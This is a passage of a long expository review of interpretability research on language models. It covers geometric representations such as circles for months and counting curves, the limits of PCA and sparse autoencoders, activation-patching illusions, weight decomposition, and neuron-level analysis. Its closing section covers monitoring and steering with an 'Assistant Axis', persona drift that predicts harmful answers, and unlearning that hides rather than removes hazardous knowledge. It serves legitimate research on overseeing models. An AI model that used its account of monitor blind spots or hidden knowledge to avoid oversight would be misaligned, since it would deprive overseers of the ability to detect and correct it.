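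PCA contributed less to this explanation than readers might infer from the plots. The researchers sorted the states by character count before applying PCA, so it could not have revealed that the model counts characters. They had first tried to understand the task with decoders and interventions alone, and made little progress. They had not realised that the model stores the width separately from the count, or that it does so only at line breaks.

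Gurnee and colleagues started with sparse features. To find these, researchers train a second network to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, which here had 10 million entries. Ten of these responded to overlapping ranges of the character count, much as place cells respond to overlapping stretches of a track. By tracing which features influenced which others on a single prompt, the team learned which quantities to look for and which heads compared them. PCA then gave a simple description of the curve and a few directions to intervene on, while the turning came from the heads' weights.

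Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

Later work suggests that a neater curve does not necessarily produce better line breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two ways of training a model with a small set of extra weights. One version was trained on the line-breaking task itself, and the other was trained to place its counts on an idealised helix. Over counts from 20 to 300, the second version matched the helix better, with an R² of 0.34 against 0.19, but its average error in placing line breaks was 7.3 characters against 4.6. Deleting the directions of the idealised helix had little effect within the usual range and increased the error only at larger widths. These results do not refute the account of Haiku, because the idealised helix has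 three dimensions and Haiku's curve needs about six. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which applies the same kind of analysis to open models, reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse features differently to find circles. They grouped dictionary features that point in similar directions and applied PCA to the part of the state that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, a small early language model, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. It also produced circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the whole group was active.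 PCA on the states of weekday and month tokens also showed circles in Llama 3 8B.

The researchers then asked the models for sums such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The number of correct answers was:

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would give about 7 correct answers for the seven days and about 12 for the twelve months. GPT-2 therefore cannot do the sums, even though it has clear circles, so a model needs more than a circle to do them.

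In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects the answer. They fitted a map from the first five principal components to positions on a circle. They then moved the state for Monday, say, to Friday's position, and set the rest of the state at that token to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state with the one from a Friday prompt. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

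This is good evidence that later layers get the starting day from the circle. It doesn't show whether they then do the addition by rotating around the circle, much as the small modular addition networks combine angles, or use the position only to identify the day and do the addition elsewhere.

### Fourteen, then February

Llama-3.1-8B seems to look up the month on a circle and do the sum elsewhere. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the model answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" They found that the starting month and the number of months to add come together in layer 18, at the last token of the question. The month itself lay on a circle throughout the model, but a circle for the answer did not reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25.

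Feucht and colleagues then used a test that can separate the two possibilities. On a circle of twelve months, 2 and 14 are the same point, so a model that turned the circle would not keep them distinct. They copied the relevant part of the state from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt. The model answered 14, because August is the eighth month and 6 + 8 = 14. Across all the month questions, it gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. When they copied the state from 6 + 8 into a month question, the model answered "February".

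The model had often computed the right sum even when it answered the month question wrongly. For twenty months after October, the sum is 10 + 20 = 30 before it is converted to a month. When the model answered questions of this kind wrongly, the copied state gave the right sum 63% of the time.

The sum involves circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. The same 28 units in layer 18 do most of the computation for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. They fall into groups that each handle one period. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the remaining units in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%.

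This account is also incomplete. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answer through the decimal circles only by making the imposed signals ten times as strong as normal, so other signals probably contribute. They also did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February.

### Seven points or a ring

Drawing a smooth ring through the seven weekdays implies that the positions between them have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly closer to Sunday. The ring might therefore represent time continuously.

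*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

For prompts that call for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the state halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day along a direction that a plot of the weekday ring leaves out.

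Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps between days on the ring either. For prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the state moved towards the centre along one day's radius instead of along the arc to the other day. In ordinary web text, the states fell into seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that a given context causes in all seven days.

They also found that small changes to the layer 2 activations affected later layers least when the activations were near one of the seven days, and more when they were between days. This is less direct evidence for seven separate states, since nobody fully understands why some regions are less sensitive. Weekdays are also discrete, so other quantities, such as a character count, could still vary continuously along a curve.

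### A grid that forms in the prompt

The circle of months forms during training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, showed that a shape can also form while a model processes a single prompt. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, then generated a long sequence by repeatedly moving from the current word to a random neighbour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only this sequence. As the sequence grew longer, the model assigned more of its predicted probability to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

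Park and colleagues averaged the states for each word at layer 26 and applied PCA. After enough steps, the first two components arranged the words in the grid. To measure this without relying on a plot, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the average states h of neighbouring words:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They took this as a sign that the model first works out the structure of the grid and then uses it to make predictions.

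When the words were weekdays, arranged on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual order stayed in the first two components and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new order well, so the largest components did not show what it was doing, as in the networks trained on two features.

### Copying as a rival explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the model can do the task without using a representation of the grid. An induction circuit is a copying mechanism built from two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's state. When "apple" comes up again, induction heads attend to the words that came straight after earlier occurrences of "apple", and the model predicts those words. In a random walk on the grid, all of them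 are neighbours of "apple", so every copied prediction is valid.

Park and colleagues had considered a copying explanation and rejected it. They calculated how accuracy would rise if the model named valid neighbours as soon as it had seen the current word once. With n words, the chance of having seen a given word after l random draws is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l,

which is 87% for 25 words and 50 draws. The model learned more slowly than this, and its accuracy rose in two phases. But this excludes only a perfect copier. An induction circuit that became more reliable as it saw more examples could also learn slowly.

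Ablation on a 4 × 4 grid gives direct evidence for the induction account. The intact model, which has 1,024 heads, had an accuracy of about 0.90. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy to about 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

Ablating the induction heads made accuracy collapse but left the grid visible in the plots, while ablating the previous-token heads made the grid disappear. A clear grid is therefore not enough for good predictions. The experiment does not rule out that the grid helps, because none of the ablations removed it while leaving the copying circuit intact.

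### Getting the grid from random vectors

The same work explains where the grid could come from. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour. If previous-token heads add a trace of it, the average state for "apple" will contain "apple" plus an average of its neighbours:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i.

Starting from 16 random vectors e, one such step is enough for PCA to draw a clear 4 × 4 grid.

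The algebra is easiest for a ring of n words, each with two neighbours. Consider a wave cos ωj that runs around the ring. Averaging its values at the two neighbours of word j gives

½[cos ω(j − 1) + cos ω(j + 1)] = cos ω cos ωj,

so the mixing step multiplies the wave by 1 + cos ω. Slow waves nearly double, and fast ones nearly cancel. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions contain all waves almost equally, so after the step the variance of the wave with k cycles is proportional to

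(1 + cos(2πk/n))².

For ten words in a ring, the cosine and sine with one cycle account for 60% of the variance, and plotting one against the other reproduces the ring. After three rounds of mixing, they would account for 87%. On a square grid, the longest waves run along the rows and columns, so plotting them against each other reproduces the grid.

The real model is more complicated. Attention heads transform the information they copy. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, but the grid appears only after many words. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) gives a fuller theory, in which the grid arises because the model is biased towards slowly varying representations.

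In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) conclude that copying is only part of the explanation and that the model also infers some of the structure. They mixed random walks from two arrangements of the same words. At intermediate mixtures, PCA found both arrangements at once, in directions at right angles to each other. They consider this hard to explain by local copying, but mixing each word with its neighbours from both arrangements might leave traces of both. When they put late-layer states from one prompt into another, the preference for one arrangement transferred almost completely. By a late layer, though, the model may already have settled its prediction by any method. Their best evidence is that adding the difference between the two arrangements' representations to the model's state moved predictions in the intended direction, while control changes of the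 same size did not.

A task that copying cannot solve would be a more decisive test of whether a model uses the grid. Suppose the prompt never contains "apple" followed by "bird", but the rest of the walk implies that the two words are neighbours. A model that used the grid could still predict "bird" after "apple", but a simple induction circuit could not, because it would have no earlier example to copy. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gives some reason to expect models to fail this test, since it finds that they form these grids and lines but have difficulty using them for further tasks.

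### Circles from the statistics of text

A random walk makes neighbouring words appear together. Ordinary text has a similar pattern, because writers mention June and July together more often than June and December. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pattern is enough to make models represent the months as a circle.

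They began with word-embedding models, which are much simpler than language models and learn only from how often words occur near one another. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. These models approximate the table

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The coordinates of the words along each principal component come from an eigenvector of this table.

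For months, Karkada and colleagues found that M depends almost entirely on the distance between two months on the calendar. The eigenvectors of M are therefore sine and cosine waves, as they are for smooth recordings. The slowest pair, with one cycle per year, draws the circle. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially over a distance σ, measured in half-years, the variance of the wave with n cycles is proportional to

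1/(1 + π²σ²n²).

With σ = 1, for example, the one-cycle waves have 3.7 times the variance of the two-cycle waves, so the circle dominates the plot. Because historical years do not wrap around, the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. The predicted shapes closely match those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal states of a large language model.

The circle does not depend only on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues removed all the month–month entries from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words and rebuilt the embeddings in 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding "May" because it is also a common verb, still formed a circle in the right order. This is because the seasons affect many other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough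 to recover the order of the months, but words for numbers were not.

The theory also explains why simple decoders work well on language models. If the leading components vary as slow waves across places or years, a weighted sum of a few of them can recover a city's latitude or the date of an event. A decoder can therefore succeed because of the statistics of the text, whether or not the model uses the quantity.

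*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. It derives the circle of months as one case and, as another, a sphere that language models form for objects in the night sky.

The proofs apply to word embeddings, but large models also adapt to context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, for instance, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer. Word co-occurrence alone also could not produce Haiku's curve for line length, because the text never states how many characters a line contains so far, and the model has to compute that number before placing it on a curve.

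### Telling a used shape from an inherited one

A model can still use a shape that comes from the statistics of text. Llama's circle of months probably comes from those statistics, and later layers read the starting month from it. It is harder to show that the model uses the arrangement of the months as well as their identity.

Swapping one month for another does not show that a model uses the months' order around the circle. Suppose a model placed the twelve months around the circle in a scrambled order, and later layers used a table to convert each position into the month's number. Replacing August with October would still change the answer in the right way. The order matters only if some later step applies one rule to all the positions, such as turning them by the same angle, because scrambling the months would then make the answers wrong.

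Haiku's boundary heads apply such a rule, using one fixed set of weights to match every count with a slightly larger width. This works because neighbouring counts lie next to each other on the curve. In Llama's date sums, the step at layer 18 follows the order of the decimal numbers, so it does not use the circular order of the months.

A model may use a shape in one task but not in another, even if the shape is present in both. Feucht and colleagues studied only questions that add months, days or hours. The circle of months could still matter for other questions, such as counting backwards from July or finding how many months separate July from September.

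## What activations alone can establish about a large model

The statistics of text can cause a model's activations for the months to form a circle, whether or not its later layers use the circular order. Since early 2025, some AI researchers have argued that this problem affects every method that decomposes the activations of a single layer, whether it returns a few principal components or millions of features. They say these methods find features of the activations, which may not be the features the model uses in its computation.

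### From the data to the activations

A model's activations are a mathematical function of its inputs, so they contain patterns from the data. Real text reflects an enormous number of relationships in the world, and a model of finite size cannot have learned to use all of them. A method that analyzes only one layer's activations selects patterns by a property of those activations, such as their variance or how briefly the patterns describe the data. It has no information about what later layers do with the activations, so it can return patterns that the model never uses and cannot identify them as unused.

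Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, treats them as unrelated, and processes every possible pair in the same way. If all the pairs in the data lie on one complicated curve, Isomap would find the curve, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model keeps track of position along it.

The method can also miss a direction that matters, because what makes a direction matter is the weights that read it. The proponents' example is a layer of ten units that approximates x². Three units are enough to show the difficulty:

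h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x − 2), and y = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃.

For the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, the outputs are 0, 1, 4 and 9. The output depends on the hidden activity only along the direction (1, 2, 2). If the four inputs are equally common, the first principal component is proportional to (1, 0.74, 0.33). This component accounts for 95% of the variance but points 36° away from (1, 2, 2), and the other two components point even further away.

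The right direction is easy to read from the output weights of this small network, but it would be much harder to find in a large model. The proponents imagine a layer of 40,000 units that computes 80,000 functions like this one, using about ten units for each. The groups of units would have to overlap, and each group might have only one direction that matters.

### Why PCA suits large models badly

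One further problem with using PCA on language models is that a model probably has to represent more concepts than a layer has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of population states, and these directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two units that represent five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart". It also describes a small network that Anthropic trained to represent 400 features with 30 units.

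Put the five concepts at equal angles around a circle, so that concept k has the direction vₖ = (cos 72°k, sin 72°k). If exactly one concept is active at a time and all are equally common, the mean is zero and the covariance matrix is

C = (1/5) Σ vₖvₖᵀ = ½ I,

where I is the identity matrix. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any of the five. It could never return more than two directions from two units anyway.

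This arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together. The directions at 0° and 144° add up to 0.62 times the direction at 72°. If these directions stand for "dog", "heart" and "apple" respectively, a dog and a heart together produce the same activation as a weak "apple".

PCA also forces its components to be at right angles. Suppose two independent features have equal variance and directions 60° apart. The principal components then lie along the sum of the two directions, with 75% of the variance, and along their difference, with 25%, so neither component matches a feature.

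A third problem is that a few units in a language model tend to have far larger values than the rest. If one unit has a standard deviation of 100 and 4,000 others have a standard deviation of 1, it accounts for 10,000 of a total variance of 14,000, or 71%. The first principal component then describes little besides that unit. Rescaling every unit to the same variance avoids this, but gives units that carry mostly noise as much weight as any other.

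### What sparse autoencoders change

Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the first clues in the line-break study, avoid the limit on the number of directions and the need for right angles. They turn a state x into a long list of feature strengths f and rebuild the state from it:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df.

Each column of D is the direction of one feature and has length one. Training adjusts E, b and D to minimise

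‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favours descriptions with few active features. D can have many more columns than the layer has units. In the layer with five concepts, the autoencoder could learn all five directions, since one active feature can rebuild each state. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used learned features of this kind in *Towards Monosemanticity* because single neurons had proved hard to interpret.

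Neither term of the autoencoder's loss measures what later layers do, so the main argument still applies. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Each colour and each shape has a direction of length one, and all four directions are at right angles. Describing a blue square as "blue" plus "square" adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum of feature strengths. A single "blue square" feature adds only √2 ≈ 1.41 and reconstructs the state equally well. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn the four combinations, even though the model uses colour and shape separately.

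Sparse autoencoders do not always learn combinations, as proponents of the argument acknowledge. If each of three features in one group could be active with each of three in another, there would be nine combinations but only six separate features. In either case, what the autoencoder learns depends on which description is sparser, and the model may use the other one.

Transcoders, a related method, predict a layer's output from its input, so they take some account of what the layer does. But they can have the same problem. If a layer only rotated the curve of x and y, a transcoder could still learn features for different stretches of the curve.

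### Objections to the argument

Some critics reply that a description can be useful without matching the model's own units. Someone who learns that a model represents red squares and red circles can work out the effect of "red" by combining the effects of the two. The proponents answer that this would equally justify using the raw activations, which also contain all the model's features in some combination. They add that if researchers have to study later layers to put the pieces together, activations alone were not enough. That is a good answer for someone who wants the mechanism, but it has less force for someone who only wants to know which concepts are present, since readable features are much more useful for that than raw numbers.

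Another objection is that weights are also incomplete evidence. A researcher could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it was safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Activations on real inputs help researchers identify A and B.

The proponents concede that their examples are not conclusive. The examples show how activations could mislead, but not how often they do in trained models. There is some evidence that the problem is real. In Lampinen's networks, one feature accounted for about ten times as much variance as another, although the networks used both equally.

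The most practical objection is that researchers can test a feature by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. If it does, the model presumably uses the feature. This would answer much of the argument if the test were reliable.

### When an intervention works through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that activation patching can mislead. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. When the researcher replaces only the component of the activations along one direction, the output can change in the expected way even though the model does not normally use that direction.

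Their smallest example is a network with one input and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals the input, x. The third unit passes x to the output. The first unit also contains x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Now run the network on x = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in activity from x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But suppose the researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The activity along this direction is 1/√2 for the first input and 5/√2 for the second. Adding the difference, 4/√2, in that direction gives

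h = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), so y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is again exactly what it would be if the direction carried the signal. The first unit's activity differed between the two inputs, and the patch passed that difference to the second unit, which is inactive on every ordinary input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical example, the model is given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", and it should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the model's choice to attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used optimisation to find a direction that would switch this signal, searching the hidden units of layer 8, in a block that earlier work had found to contribute little.

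The researchers measured how far a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no preference on average. Patching along the direction they found reduced it by 46.7%, but patching all the hidden units in the block did not reduce it at all. The block has 3,072 hidden units and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions cannot affect anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. They found another direction in the model's running state, to which every layer adds its output. Patching along it had an effect of 140.7%, and 127.5% remained after a similar removal, so the evidence that the model uses this direction is much stronger than for the first.

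### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They see it as a property of distributed representations, because activity naturally varies in directions that later weights ignore, and a faithful direction may include some of that variation.

They make the point with the same three-unit network. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When they keep only the second part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test even the unit that carries the signal looks illusory.

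That calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say rescaling it to length one would make the loss larger, but in this network rescaling removes the loss completely. The hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. However, the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output and every direction reduces to the same effective part. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. GPT-2's block has hundreds of effective dimensions, so the test can separate directions there.

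Wu and colleagues also object that the GPT-2 result is weak. Patching along the direction in the hidden units changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference between names, because several parts of the model contribute to the signal and one part may not be able to reverse the answer alone. This is reasonable, but it leaves the GPT-2 demonstration less dramatic than the one in the toy network.

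A successful patch shows that changing a direction can change the model's output. To show that the model normally relies on that direction, a researcher also has to find which parts of the network write to it and which parts read from it.

Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way, has a similar weakness. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector to steer a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Directions that arise in ordinary training may behave more simply than vectors optimised for these effects. Still, the experiment shows that a direction can steer successfully at one strength without having a single meaning.

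### Decomposing the weights

If the missing information is in the weights, researchers can decompose the weights directly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, building on two earlier methods, Attribution-based and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition.

They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

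W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Piece c reads the activity along v_c and writes its result along u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. All the pieces must add up to the original weights, but only a few should be needed for any given input.

The model must also keep working when the unnecessary pieces are removed in any combination. Otherwise, the decomposition could include a meaningless piece P and its opposite, −P. Removing both would change nothing, so neither would seem to matter, but removing only one could ruin the output. The earlier stochastic method tried removals at random. Bushnaq and colleagues train against the most damaging removals, which makes it harder for such pairs to remain in the decomposition.

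They report that many of the resulting pieces have readable roles, and that some computations in attention layers are spread over several heads. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The pieces are much closer to a mechanism than a plot of activations is, because each one is part of what the network uses to compute. However, the model is tiny by current standards.

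Weights alone do not determine a unique decomposition either. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix equals e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ for any two perpendicular unit vectors e₁ and e₂. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) therefore uses activations to narrow the choice. Its method learns features of the activations and pieces of a weight matrix together, and uses a piece only when its matching feature is active. The pieces must also reproduce the matrix's own output, so the method doesn't need to trace every error through all the later layers.

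Cao and colleagues tested this on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. To measure how readable the pieces were, they gave a language model five texts, four that activate one piece and one that activates a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For the Gemma-2-2B matrix, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% with those from Bushnaq's method, which is no better than guessing.

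However, Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination, because including it had mixed or negative effects. They also tie each piece to a feature chosen partly for how well it describes the activations. Some of the original argument therefore applies again, and a readable piece may combine things that the model treats separately.

Superposition also limits what researchers can learn from weights. In the layer with five concepts, a later unit that reads the "apple" direction also receives 0.31 times the strength of "dog", because cos 72° ≈ 0.31. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A large interference weight can suggest a functional link between two features that never occur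 together. The same research group had already found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active at the same time across millions of tokens. Researchers therefore need activations as well as weights to find out which connections matter.

### The return to single neurons

Other researchers now question whether models need to be decomposed into new features. They have returned to neurons, which in a language model usually means the hidden units of the blocks between attention layers. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders.

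In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on which activations are considered too weak to count and on what qualifies as a single job.

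Earlier studies reached very different conclusions. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to weaker tools and older architectures, and argues that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses have a common origin. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the neuron represented two unrelated concepts.

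In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested this view in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

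Neurons also seem easier to understand when researchers look at what each one contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" in two contexts with little else in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords. In the paper's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

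Studying neurons avoids part of the problem with activations. Each neuron in a language model passes through its own nonlinear function, which rules out most of the rescalings that can give a linear network arbitrary principal components. Each neuron also has fixed output weights, so researchers know exactly what it adds to the model's running state.

Models may typically need more active neurons than the result from Qwen suggests. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in error in 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest. An explanation of a single prediction could therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron is easy to describe.

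A list of neuron descriptions, even if correct, would not explain how the model computes, just as describing each of the 6502 microprocessor's 3,510 transistors as a simple switch would not explain how the chip adds. Tigges and colleagues also trace which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and an explanation would have to come from this kind of work.

### Monitoring and steering without a mechanism

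A compressed description can be useful even if it explains very little. Without a full account of the circuit, a researcher can monitor a model using a signal that reliably changes when behaviour goes wrong, or steer it using a change to the activations that has the desired effect.

This kind of use is becoming more important to AI companies. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on decomposing models to understand them fully, and now puts more effort into monitoring and investigating unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less.

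*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is one of the best examples. Chatbots normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can also play other characters. The researchers asked three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a ghost and a bard. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. For each role that a model played well enough, they averaged the activations from a middle layer over its answers, and then applied PCA to the averages.

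Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The first component had fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. Its pattern across roles was similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour lay almost at one end of this component but nearer the middle of the others.

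The low counts describe only the differences between role averages. In ordinary chats, the components together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the activations. The counts also depend on the researchers' list of roles, just as the number of dimensions in motor cortex depends on which reaches are tested.

For monitoring and steering, Lu and colleagues used a closely related direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average state of the ordinary assistant minus the average state across the roles. During simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the assistant end of this axis. The models drifted away from that end when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

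This drift partly predicted bad behaviour. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance left much unexplained. The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

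To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum value τ for the activity along the axis. If v is the axis and h the model's state, they replace the state with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the activity along the axis. With v of length one and τ = 5, a state at 3 moves up to 5, while a state at 7 stays where it is. They applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. They chose these settings by comparing results on the same kinds of tests, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere.

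The experiment shows that the axis is useful for controlling the model, but not how the model represents a character, why some conversations move the model along the axis, or which later computations turn that movement into a refusal. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction probably misses part of what makes up the assistant. A monitor based on leading components could also miss a harmful signal that accounts for little of the variance.

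Single neurons offer another way to monitor and steer a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which are harder to interpret.

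The mechanism matters more when a developer wants to know whether a dangerous ability is gone. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models gave fewer correct answers, but a monitor that tracked only those answers would not have shown whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.
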